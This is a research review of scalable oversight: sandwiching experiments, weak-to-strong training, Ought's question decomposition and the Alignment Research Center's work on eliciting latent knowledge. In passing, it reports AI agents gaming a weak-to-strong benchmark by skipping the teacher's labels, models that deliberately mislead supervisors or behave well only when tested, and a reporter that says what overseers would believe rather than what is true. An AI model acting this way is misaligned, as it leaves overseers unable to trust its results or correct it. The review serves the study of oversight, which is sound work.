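# Scalable oversight at independent nonprofit labs: aims, methods and measures of progress

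## What scalable oversight is for and why it is hard to measure

Scalable oversight is a branch of AI safety research that studies how people can supervise AI systems that are better than they are at the task being supervised. The name dates from a 2016 list of open problems in machine learning. Most methods since then give the person help, often from other AI systems, and structure that help so that the person is less likely to accept a bad answer.

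Suppose an AI agent writes a change to a large program overnight, and an engineer has to approve it. The change is several thousand lines long and passes the automatic tests, but the engineer could not have written it. Reading it all would take a week, and the engineer would still not understand parts of it. A mathematician with a long AI-written proof has the same problem, as does a research lead whose agents report a surprising result. Any of them can approve the work, but it is unclear whether their approval is evidence that the work is correct.

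Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, collect reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. Anthropic said that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development work as of August 2026. Here, "leads" means that Claude does most of a task from a broad request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the work. The definition doesn't require the person to understand what they approve. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm reviewers long before the output becomes too hard for an expert to understand. The two standard definitions of scalable oversight also differ over whether the problem is that reviewers lack time or ability.

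### Two definitions

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) treats scalable oversight as a problem of limited time. Its example is a robot that cleans an office. The designers want to know how happy the user would be after inspecting the result closely for a few hours. Nobody can do that for every training attempt, so training has to rely on quick checks, such as whether any dirt is visible, and a robot that hides the mess under the rug does well on those. The remedy the paper discusses at most length is to give the robot the result of a close inspection on a small fraction of its attempts, so that it can learn which quick checks predict that result. As a first experiment, the paper suggests giving the reward on a random 10% of attempts in a simple control task, to see whether the system still learns nearly as fast.

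Six years later, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, defined the problem as supervising systems that may "outperform us on most skills relevant to the task at hand". In the 2016 version, the supervisor can reach the right verdict but lacks the resources to do so often, whereas in the 2022 version the supervisor may be unable to reach it at all. Spot checks help only with the first difficulty, since carefully checking one answer in ten is no use if the careful check gets it wrong. Bowman and colleagues also include models that deliberately mislead their supervisors.

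Later work mostly follows the 2022 definition and widens it. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) describes weaker but trustworthy systems supervising stronger ones, where the weaker side may be people, smaller models or a group of imperfect evaluators. The overseer is the person, model or combination of the two that judges the AI's work. The capability gap is how much better the supervised system is than its overseer at a particular task, so the same model can be far ahead of a person in chemistry and behind the same person at working out what a client meant by an email. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists a Google DeepMind team for "amplified oversight", which is another name for the same field.

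### Three uses of a verdict

In training, the overseer's verdicts become a reward signal, a set of scores for the model's outputs. The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and training pushes the assistant towards answers that the predictor rates highly. Errors in the reward signal are especially harmful because training reinforces whatever earns a high score. If raters tend to miss a certain mistake when it is explained confidently, training can produce more confident explanations and more of the mistake. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Scalable Oversight*, an entry in LessWrong's wiki, gives the field two aims, which are to develop a training signal that resists reward hacking and to make AI outputs easier for people to evaluate.

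Developers need to evaluate a model before they release it. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) describes a hypothetical model that writes a million lines of very complicated code. Evaluators would have to determine whether the code does what the user meant, whether it is safe to run, and whether the model answers questions about it honestly. The model is not being trained on their verdicts at this stage, unless the developers retrain it until it passes, but one mistaken approval can release a faulty system to every user.

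The same kind of judgement is used for monitoring after a release. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), developers typically have one frontier AI agent watch another by reading its actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them. Overman and Bayati's method is a more formal example. At each step, the main agent proposes several actions and scores them by its own preferences. A set of weaker overseers scores the same actions, along with a safe default such as doing nothing. The system penalises an action more the further the overseers' scores for it are from their scores for the default, then takes the action that scores best after the penalty. The penalty's weight is a single number that rises after a harmful step and falls after a harmless one. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of harm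 settles at or below a target the user has chosen, but the proof requires someone or something to recognise after each step whether harm occurred.

### No answer key

To test any oversight method, a researcher has to compare the overseer's verdicts with the correct answers, or ground truth. In the cases that motivate the work, nobody has those answers, and anyone who did could do the overseeing directly. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey, treats this as true by definition, because the tasks that call for scalable oversight are exactly those that people struggle to evaluate. The survey also raises the practical question of how an overseer should respond when a system trained with scalable oversight appears to be misbehaving. The overseer may have caught a fault, or may have failed to follow something correct.

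Progress is easier to measure in much of AI safety than in scalable oversight. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents work on ten faults, including deception and sycophancy, partly because public benchmarks for such faults already exist. They contrast these faults with scalable oversight, where flawed human judgement can let errors through.

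So researchers use stand-ins for the real cases. They take questions with known answers, hide the answers from the overseer, and create the capability gap on purpose, for instance by choosing people who lack the relevant knowledge or by using a small model as the overseer. Nearly all the field's numbers come from these tests, though researchers dispute whether success on them carries over to the real cases.

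### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) starts from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. GPT-3 was trained on a vast amount of medical text and could plausibly have given better health advice than strangers on Reddit, but by default it wrote like a random internet user. Cotra proposed working on such cases as practice for the larger alignment problem. She wanted "fuzzy" tasks, which have no automatic signal of success. Go does not qualify, even when the program is superhuman, because winning or losing provides that signal.

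In a sandwiching test, the model's knowledge falls between that of non-experts and that of experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model, and the experts mark the result only at the end. Cotra endorsed a reader's demand that no data from the experts be used in training at all. Another reader compared the non-experts to a business owner who needs a contract but knows no law, with the model as the lawyer. The reader said this problem is centuries old and has no good solution in practice.

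Bowman and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested a simplified version. Participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and an answer key replaced the experts. The questions came from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions from school to professional level, and from QuALITY, which asks about stories of about 5,000 words. For the stories, participants had five minutes, too little time to read the text. Five people worked on each task, answering 100 questions with help from a 52-billion-parameter chat model, then a different 100 without it.

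| Average accuracy | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best result | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates, no five-minute limit) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model beat either alone by a clear margin. They were given no special technique beyond conversation, but worked out some of their own. On the exam questions, they asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question and reset the conversation in between, which exposed inconsistent answers. On the stories, they asked the model for a quotation and looked it up.

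The result is weaker than the table suggests. The averages leave out one participant per task because those two scored 84% and 89% unaided and beat the model, so there was no gap to test. That is fair under the design, but it removes the people the model was least likely to help. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which nobody supervising a superhuman system will get. The confidence figures are the most worrying part. On MMLU, the model's help raised average confidence from 54% to 80% while accuracy rose from 57% to 75%, so participants went from slightly underrating themselves to overrating themselves. Even when their pooled vote reached the highest confidence the scale allowed, it was wrong on 19% of those MMLU questions.

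Sandwiching experiments also become outdated as models improve, because the design needs a model that is worse than the experts. Researchers have to find harder questions for each stronger generation of models.

### Weak-to-strong training

Burns and colleagues, at OpenAI, took people out of the experiment altogether and let a small model play the human. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Train a small model on correct labels for some task. Its accuracy is the weak score.
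2. Have the small model label fresh examples, mistakes included, and train a large model on those labels. The large model's accuracy is the method's score.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling, the best the large model can do.

The measure of success is the performance gap recovered, the share of the distance between weak score and ceiling that the method closes. In slightly different words, *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives it as

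performance gap recovered = (method − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

In an invented example, the small model scores 60%, the ceiling is 90%, and the large model trained on the small one's labels scores 75%. The method has gained 15 of a possible 30 points, which gives a value of 0.5. A value of 0 means that the large model did no better than its teacher, 1 means that it reached the ceiling despite the teacher's mistakes, and a negative value means that it did worse than its teacher. The result depends heavily on the gap between the small model's score and the ceiling. With a ceiling of 80%, the same 15 points would give 0.75. If the gap were only 3 points, an error of one point in measuring the large model's score would shift the result by about 0.33.

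The large model is trained to copy its teacher, so it is not obvious why the value should ever exceed 0. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, it would copy the teacher's errors too. Burns and colleagues favour the explanation that a large model has already learned much about the task from its earlier training on text, so the labels only have to bring that out. In their tests, larger students repeated fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones did.

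With a teacher at the level of GPT-2, a 2019 model, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks. Adding a training term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels, raised this to nearly 80%. On the data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward model, the task closest to actual oversight, plain training recovered only about 10%. When the teacher was much weaker than the student, accuracy on this task often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data, as the student began to fit the teacher's errors. The later theoretical bounds in *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) are consistent with this. They trace the main limits to the weak teacher and the training objective, and suggest not training too long on weak labels.

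Burns and colleagues distinguish weak-to-strong training, which accepts poor supervision and relies on the model to generalise beyond it, from scalable oversight, which tries to improve the supervision. Researchers can use the formula to score both approaches.

If a computer can calculate a score, AI agents can work to raise it. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 did this. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning four known methods on a set of chat preferences and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, neither of which they had worked on. But *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the full account of the experiment by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that one of the top methods produced a gain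 of only half a point in Anthropic's production training, which was within the noise. Some agents also gamed the test. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it had the strong model pick that answer without using the teacher. The researchers caught and disqualified such entries.

### Work outside the companies

People at large AI companies did much of this groundwork. Six research organisations outside those companies have each worked on a different part of the problem.

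Ought worked on dividing hard questions into small ones. In a comment on Cotra's post, it described its research assistant, Elicit, as an example of the work she was proposing. The Alignment Research Center looks for ways to get a model to report its knowledge. Its head, Paul Christiano, expects better graders to help only for the next few model generations (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Resolution, Geoffrey Irving's new organisation (gustaf 2026, *Transcript*), studies debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. Separate experiments compare debate with other protocols, which are fixed rules for how AI systems and an overseer interact before a verdict. FAR.AI studies the use of lie detectors to select which of a model's answers get a closer check. Transluce plans to train a model that can test and answer questions about another model's behaviour (Steinhardt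 2026, *Foundation Models for Oversight*). Sampura Research works on combining human and AI judgement.

Other nonprofits, such as METR, Redwood Research and LawZero, work on related problems. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, for example, is about when people could safely leave safety research and strategic decisions entirely to AI systems.

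## Ought: dividing hard questions into small ones

Ought was a nonprofit that spent about five years on what it called factored cognition, the idea that people who can't judge an answer as a whole may still be able to judge it piece by piece. Someone splits a hard question into parts, each small enough for a worker to answer without seeing the rest, and the workers' answers are combined to answer the original question.

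Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces this approach with a thought experiment. A person has fifteen minutes and a computer to answer a question from an unfamiliar field of physics, and will probably fail. But suppose the person can hand up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves, who also get fifteen minutes each but run so fast that their answers come back immediately. If every copy has 100 assistants of its own, there are 10,100 assistants in total, none of whom works for longer than fifteen minutes. Ought wanted to know what such a group could do, and which tasks it could not do however many levels of assistants it had.

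### Iterated amplification

The idea matters for AI because of a training method that Paul Christiano, a member of Ought's board, developed while at OpenAI. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, call it iterated amplification. It is meant for tasks that no person can do or judge alone. A person, H, trains a model, X, and may use copies of X as assistants:

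1. H takes a question, asks X a subquestion, reads the answer and asks another. After a fixed number of these, H answers the original question.
2. A second model learns to predict H's choices, meaning which subquestions to ask and how to combine the answers.
3. That second model takes H's place and, with copies of X, answers many more questions.
4. X trains on the results until it can give similar answers directly, without subquestions.

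The four steps run at the same time. At first X answers at random, so H gets no help from it and X learns only the simple answers that H can give alone. Once X can handle simple questions, H can use it to answer slightly harder ones, which X learns next. If all goes well, X ends up approximating the answers of an enormous team of copies of H, without anyone having to assemble that team. But the trained X generally won't follow the team's steps, so the tree of subquestions doesn't explain how X reaches an answer.

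Christiano and colleagues use the example of deciding which of two designs for a public transit system is better. H might ask which design is more useful, which costs more, and what could go wrong with each. The copy of X that gets the cost question then asks about construction, maintenance, disruption to the city, and how to weigh present costs against future ones. The copy that gets the construction question asks what comparable projects cost and how this one differs. A worker could answer those questions without knowing that anyone is comparing two designs.

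The answers to the smaller questions are then used to answer the larger ones. The cost of comparable projects, adjusted for the differences, gives a construction estimate. Adding maintenance and disruption gives a total cost, which H weighs against usefulness and risk. That last step involves value judgements, such as which risks are acceptable, and the hope is that X learns these from how H combines the answers. The split doesn't have to be efficient, because X can still learn from ten copies of itself that do only 10% better than one.

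Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five kinds of puzzle. In one, the task is to find where an item ends up after many rounds of the same shuffle. To find its place after 16 rounds, it is enough to ask where it is after eight, and then where an item starting there would be after eight more. X learned the puzzles almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the splitting procedure per puzzle type, while ordinary training took tens of millions of labelled examples. But a hand-written program split the questions in place of H, and Christiano and colleagues say the experiments therefore don't show whether people can split up real questions. Ought set out to test that with human volunteers.

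### Relays and trees

The first experiment ran from September to November 2018. *Solving math problems by relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes how 103 programmers worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming problems. Each programmer had ten minutes with a shared document and a code editor, then passed both to someone who had not seen the earlier work.

The players worked for a total of 48 hours, starting 40 problems and solving four. A single player would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes per problem. The relay averaged 72 minutes per problem, so many problems probably got too little time for any method to solve them. Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that a relay of inexperienced players is "probably" less efficient than working alone.

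The individual failures are more useful than the total. In the longest chain, 41 players worked on one problem without fixing a one-line bug, because ten minutes each was too short to understand the program and find the fault. One participant recalled opening ten-page documents that took the whole turn to read. The same participant made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

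Relay players could read everything that came before, but Ought's other program, Mosaic, arranged questions in a tree and showed each participant only one. To keep the trees manageable, Ought (2018) had experts, called oracles, answer the less interesting subquestions directly.

In March 2019 Ought switched from having people divide up the work of producing an answer to having them divide up the work of checking one. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons. Checking an answer can be easier than producing it, as with a Sudoku. Where experts or trained models can already produce good answers, that ability doesn't need to be rebuilt from small steps. A judgment that one answer is better than another can also serve as a reward signal.

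In the new experiments, a judge had to say what a reviewer thought of a music album, but could read no more than 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review, and one was honest while the other tried to get a wrong answer accepted. The judge could ask up to six questions, each of which went to a fresh judge who chose between the two experts' replies in the same way. Nobody could misquote the review. The arrangement is close to debate, which also reduces a hard question to a small one.

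Ought's test of success was whether the judge consistently chose the honest answer, even against a very strong opponent. By October 2019, Ought had not shown that judges could do this. One tree of questions went on for more than two months without a verdict, after 42 subquestions and 195 assignments to 22 people. Ought had also expected good strategies to emerge as participants tried to win, but many of those they tried suited only album reviews and the rules of the game. Its staff decided to devise strategies themselves and start with much smaller trees.

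### Judging arguments one step at a time

Ought (2020) reported on the smaller trees in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that they were at least 90% sure was true, or at least 90% sure was false. In either case, the expert then argued for the claim using subclaims and short quotations. A second expert chose quotations that undermined the argument. Each judge saw one step, such as a subclaim with its quotations, and used that evidence to estimate how likely it was to be true. The argument passed only if every step passed, so one weak step was enough to reject a false claim.

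The analysis covers 49 arguments and 2,722 judgements. About half of the arguments were for true claims. Ought cared most about precision, which in the table is the share of accepted claims that were true. Recall is the share of true claims that the judges accepted.

| What the judges saw | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| The claim with quotations | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
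| The claim, subclaims and quotations, one step at a time | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

These figures are fragile. The precision of 0.91 comes from eleven accepted claims, ten of them true. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, so the result depends on the pass mark and the method of combining their estimates. Ought chose both after seeing the data, separately for each row, and precision fell to 0.60 with another setting. It also found no clear difference between the second and third rows, although some judges in the third had more text to read. The lack of a clear difference is a problem for the whole approach, which relies on deeper trees doing better.

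Ought concluded that the method could tell some valid arguments from invalid ones but was brittle. It hoped to show that accuracy rises with depth, and eventually to have untrained judges check claims about whole collections of books. A reader of Evans's post announcing the results later commented that they looked inconclusive and that no update had followed, and asked what this implied for alignment methods that depend on factored cognition.

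### How context gets lost

Some of the errors came from the splitting itself. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The quotations offered in support called the characters "rich kids" and "brats", and a judge who saw only those words could reasonably accept it. The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties. Other parts of the review point to this, for example by mentioning that one of them is a college graduate, but the hints are scattered and the opposing expert had only 200 characters of quotation to answer with. Ought writes the pattern as two probabilities, for a claim S, a quotation q and the full text t:

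P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1

The claim seems likely from the quotation alone but very unlikely given the rest of the text. Even a careful judge who sees only the quotation will get it wrong, and adding judges won't help, because they're all missing the same text.

Missing evidence was even harder to point out. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims covered the film's politics and the reviewer's excitement that the film was spreading, and judges accepted the conclusion. In fact, the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The opposing expert could reply only with quotations, and no single sentence exposed the gap. At one intermediate pass mark, nine false claims passed, and in eight of them judges had overlooked missing evidence. Ought proposed letting the opposing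 expert object in their own words and using simpler steps in larger trees, though large trees had stalled the 2019 experiments.

### Supervising the process

By 2022 Ought was building Elicit, an assistant for reading research papers, and had restated its aim. Stuhlmüller and Byun's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022) contrasts two ways to build an AI system. Developers train an outcome-based system as a whole, according to how good its final results look. A process-based system works through steps that a person can understand, and an overseer supervises those steps.

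Suppose someone asks whether iron supplements would do them good. An outcome-based system could learn to write answers that users rate highly. Ought's process-based version first establishes what kind of iron and which benefits the person has in mind, then searches for studies. For each study, it checks whether the participants resemble the person, whether it was a randomised trial and how high the risk of bias is. It discards the studies that fail these checks and summarises the rest.

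Ought gives two reasons to prefer process-based methods. For questions such as the effects of a policy over several decades, there are no outcomes to train on. Where outcomes can be measured, training on the measure encourages reward hacking. Ought acknowledges that training a system end to end almost always improves whichever measure one picks, and that the parts lose their separate meanings in the process. In computer vision and language processing, end-to-end systems had already displaced more structured ones. Ought hoped that process-based methods would be good enough to switch to if early advanced systems caused trouble.

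Some evidence for the approach came from mathematics. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* found that a reward model was much more reliable when it learned from feedback on each step rather than only on the final answer, but left open whether this would hold outside mathematics.

Ought ran its own test in Elicit. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) starts with a simple program that picks the most relevant paragraph of a paper and has a language model answer from it. A developer runs the program on questions with known answers, checks a record of every step to find where it went wrong, splits or rewrites the faulty step, and tries again. Reppert and colleagues did this for two tasks on reports of medical trials, then applied the method from the second task to questions about natural language processing papers.

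| Task | Test items | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the trial use a placebo? | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| Which experiments does the paper report? | 50 | 40% | 70% |
| Which groups did each trial compare? | 50 | 55% | 86% |
| How well did participants stick to the treatment? | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Questions about language-processing papers | 100 | 38% | 69% |

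The gains are large, and the last row suggests that they carry over to another field. The record of steps also showed where the gains came from. On the first task, the developers had written two lines of reasoning. In one, the model worked out which groups the trial compared and whether any of them received a placebo, much as a person would. In the other, it checked every paragraph for a mention of a placebo, and nearly all the improvement came from this second line. A simple search for words like "placebo" scored 94%, but only 10% on describing the placebo. Reppert and colleagues say that their decompositions helped mostly by letting the model make better use of long texts, which models of the time handled poorly.

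This is a weaker test of oversight than the experiments with judges, because the supervisor was a developer who always had the correct answer. Progress now meant higher accuracy from a program whose steps a person could inspect. Nobody tested whether an overseer without the answers could catch a stronger system's mistakes.

### The move to Elicit, and decomposition since

In September 2023 Ought turned Elicit into a separate public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Ought sold the intellectual property to the new company, and most of the staff moved there (Ought, 2023). The three board members who made the decision, including Christiano, had no conflicting interest in the new company and relied on an independent valuation. They argued that Elicit could raise money and grow in this form. Ought kept a stake and expected to do very little for the next few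 years, though it might resume work if Elicit made a profit. Elicit raised $9 million and reported more than 200,000 monthly users among researchers. Its announcement describes a research product and does not mention oversight.

Reppert and colleagues had expected models to take over the splitting of questions, with people still able in principle to follow each step. The shift to models is well under way. The work that Claude "leads" at Anthropic starts from a broad request, and the model decides much of how to divide it into steps. Research on how to delegate subtasks also continues, including a 2026 result from Sampura Research.

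Following the steps is harder. AISI describes monitoring in which one agent reads another's reasoning text. This is close to what Ought had in mind, but Reppert and colleagues point out that when a model writes out its reasoning and then answers, nobody can be sure the answer depended on that reasoning. In a decomposed system, they note, a separate call to the model can receive the written reasoning and nothing else it could use to solve the task, so the answer has to come from steps the overseer can read.

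## The Alignment Research Center: getting a model to report what it knows

Ought wanted AI systems to work in steps that a person could read. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does mostly theoretical work, asks what to do if the most capable systems don't work that way. A large neural network may learn facts about the world that never show up in its output and that its overseers couldn't discover. ARC calls the problem of getting the network to state those facts "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK).

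### The vault and the reporter

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain the problem using the example of a diamond in a vault. The vault's defences are too complicated for the owner to operate, so an AI system operates them, and the owner can only watch through a camera. Part of the system, a network called the predictor, takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera would show next. The system searches through many sequences and carries out the one whose predicted footage people would rate highest.

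Some of those sequences may let a thief replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The footage looks fine, so people rate it highly. But the predictor could hardly have predicted that footage correctly without accounting for the tampering, so in some sense it "knows" that the diamond is gone. Christiano and colleagues think it would be sensible for the owner to add more cameras, but a system that searches for good-looking footage may find a way around those too.

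ARC would rather get the answer from the predictor itself, so it adds a second output to the network, the reporter, which has access to the predictor's internal workings and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" If the reporter is honest, the owner can reject any plan that involves tampering without understanding how the tampering works. Transluce has a related aim in training models to answer questions about other models.

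### Two reporters with the same score

The obvious way to train a reporter is to have people answer questions about scenes so simple that they are sure what happened, then adjust the reporter until its answers match theirs. Researchers hope it will then answer harder questions honestly too.

At least two very different reporters would pass this training. The direct translator finds the part of the predictor's working that represents the diamond and puts it into human terms. The human simulator looks only at the actions and the predicted footage, works out what a person would conclude from them, and gives that as its answer. This is how each would answer the question of whether the diamond is in the vault:

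| What happens | Person's label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No | No |
| A thief clumsily covers the camera and takes it | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the footage perfectly | Yes (wrong) | No | Yes (wrong) |

Training uses only scenes like the first three, where people can trust their own labels. Both reporters get all of them right, so nothing in the data favours the translator.

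Adding scenes like the fourth makes the problem worse. Each label records what a person concludes from the footage and actions. The human simulator gives that same conclusion, so it matches every label, including the wrong ones. The translator answers honestly, so it matches only the correct labels, and every labeling mistake counts against it. If training produces the simulator, the owner is again choosing plans by how they look.

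### Builder and breaker

ARC measured progress on this problem with a game that its researchers play on paper:

1. A builder proposes a training method.
2. A breaker describes a possible world in which the method might fail, including how the predictor works and how people answer questions.
3. The builder describes the honest reporter that the method should produce in that world.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that the method could produce instead.

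The builder can win the round by showing that the breaker's world makes no sense, or that the method would still produce the honest reporter there. Otherwise the builder needs a new method. A method succeeds only if nobody can find a world in which it fails.

The world can be unlikely, but the reporter must fail blatantly in it, by giving a plainly wrong answer to a simple question when the predictor clearly has the right information. This keeps the game from becoming an argument about what "know" means. In most of the worlds in the 2021 report, both the predictor and the people reason with Bayes nets, which are sets of variables linked by probabilities. Christiano and colleagues accept that real networks are messier, but they would find it odd if a method worked on messy networks and failed on such a simple one.

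In one round, the builder suggests having one person operate the vault, try to fool a second person who is watching, and then write the labels. Suppose the camera's software has 100 flaws a person could think of. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42, and uses number 9 to hide a theft. The observer checks for flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing, and concludes the diamond is safe. The operator labels it stolen. A reporter that imitates this observer now gets the question wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

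The breaker answers with a reporter that imitates a much more thorough observer, who checks for all 100 flaws every time. The operator and the observer have the same basic understanding of the world, so a thorough enough observer can work out anything the operator can. This reporter matches the labels as well as the translator does. Later, the AI system finds an attack that depends on a physical effect in transistors unknown to any person. Even the most thorough human observer would see nothing wrong, so the reporter answers that the diamond is safe.

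Next, the builder gives people AI assistants, so that they can learn about transistors too. The assistants might come from iterated amplification, the method Ought was exploring, or from debate, which Resolution studies with proofs. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these methods work as well as anyone could hope, and still find a counterexample. Training may give a network knowledge that takes far more computation to explain to people than to acquire. For example, a model that predicts how proteins fold may take much less computation to train than one that can explain why they fold that way. ARC wants a method that needs only slightly more computation than ordinary training, so even a perfect version of debate or amplification might leave the overseer ignorant of something the strongest model knows.

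Other proposals keep the data as it is and penalise features that the human simulator is likely to have. One rewards a reporter for answering early in the predictor's computation. The predictor presumably works out that a thief has taken the diamond before it works out what the camera will show, so the honest answer should be available first. The breaker's counterexample is a thief who rigs the camera and then takes the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether it is safe isn't yet settled. The reporter can therefore answer "safe" before the predictor has worked out whether the theft happens.

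Every proposal in the 2021 report failed on some counterexample, though some of the penalties looked promising in combination. Christiano gave a 50% chance that a solution for the worst case exists and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. The game is quick because a researcher can test many methods on paper in the time it takes to program one. But a method could pass only because none of the players thought of a world in which it fails.

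### The prize

In early 2022 ARC invited outsiders to submit proposals. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered between $5,000 and $50,000 for a training method that survived the known counterexamples, including ones that might never come up in practice. ARC reported receiving 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. An early batch of 30 proposals from 25 people had earned $70,000.

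Nobody received more than $20,000, well short of the maximum prize, and ARC continued to treat the problem as open. The contest was more successful at teaching people about the problem, which was one of its stated purposes. Jacob Hilton, one of the early winners, is now ARC's vice-president of research. When ARC announced another contest in 2026, it described its earlier prizes as either more educational or less central to its work.

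### From honest answers to explanations

*Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes ARC's next approach, which still starts from the vault. It aims to distinguish cases in which the predictor expects the diamond to "actually" stay from those in which it expects the diamond only to appear to stay. Usually the camera shows a diamond because there is one in front of it. If researchers had an explanation of the predictor's usual reasoning, they might be able to flag a case in which it predicts the same footage for a different reason. This wouldn't require a reporter to translate what the predictor knows.

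ARC's approach to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) required an explanation of a neural network precise enough for a computer to use. A mathematical proof would be ideal, but proofs about large networks are infeasible. ARC turned to heuristic arguments, which estimate a quantity by making reasonable assumptions and revising them when someone points out a reason to. The standard assumption is that two things are independent unless there's a known connection. In 2022 ARC released a paper on how to make this reasoning precise, a problem it then considered central to its work on ELK.

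Michael Winer, an ARC researcher, writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) that work on anomaly detection is mostly on hold and that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. ARC first wants to explain why neural networks perform well at all.

ARC's later work is at least easier to test than ELK. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) describes ELK as convincing philosophy for which it was hard to think of experiments on current models. By then ARC had organised its research around what it calls the matching sampling principle. This states that, for any type of network, there is a way to use the weights of randomly chosen networks of that type to estimate their average behaviour at least as accurately as by running them on sample inputs, for the same amount of computation.

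### Why compare with sampling?

Nearly everyone tests a model by sampling, which means running it on many inputs and assuming that it will behave similarly on the rest. ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it never makes that assumption. Winer says that ARC has no clear definition beyond this, but gives an example from number theory.

Take the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, about 1.07 billion of them, and ask what fraction have an even number of prime factors. Suppose someone factorises 100 at random and finds that 60 have an even number and 40 an odd number. Sampling gives an estimate of 60%. A mechanistic estimator starts from the assumption that even and odd are equally likely, and that one number's result carries no information about another's. It counts the 100 results as known and keeps its estimate of one half for all the others:

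0.5 + (60 − 40) / (2 × 2³⁰) ≈ 0.50000001

The true fraction is very close to one half, so the second estimate is much better, even though both used the same 100 factorisations. The second estimate could still have been badly wrong if the numbers followed a pattern that its assumptions ignored. ARC is betting that such patterns always have a reason, and that an estimator can use the reason once a person or program has found it.

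The comparison matters for safety because some failures are too rare for sampling to find. Suppose a failure needs three independent conditions, each of which holds for one input in a million. The failure then happens once in 10¹⁸ inputs, and a tester would need about that many samples to see it. A tester who knew about the three conditions could use a few million samples to estimate how often each holds, then multiply the results. A capable model might also recognise a test and behave well in it, as the Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* points out. More samples wouldn't help in that case.

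### Results on random networks

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents ARC's strongest result so far. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple neural network in which each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights and then applies a simple function, such as setting negative numbers to zero. The task is to estimate the average output of a particular MLP with random weights over random inputs.

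Their method estimates the network's average output without running any inputs through it. It starts with a statistical description of the inputs, which follow a bell curve, and calculates how each layer changes that description. The simplest version tracks averages and overall spread. Versions that need more computation also track how pairs of units vary together, then how groups of three or four do, which captures departures from the bell curve. The average calculated at the last layer is the estimate.

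Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a typical error of ε in a network n units wide. Wu and colleagues prove that their best method takes time proportional to n/ε², which is faster by a factor of n. The proof applies to networks with a fixed number of layers and a particular class of functions between them, when ε is small enough. In experiments with networks 256 units wide, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and between 10 and 100 with four. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

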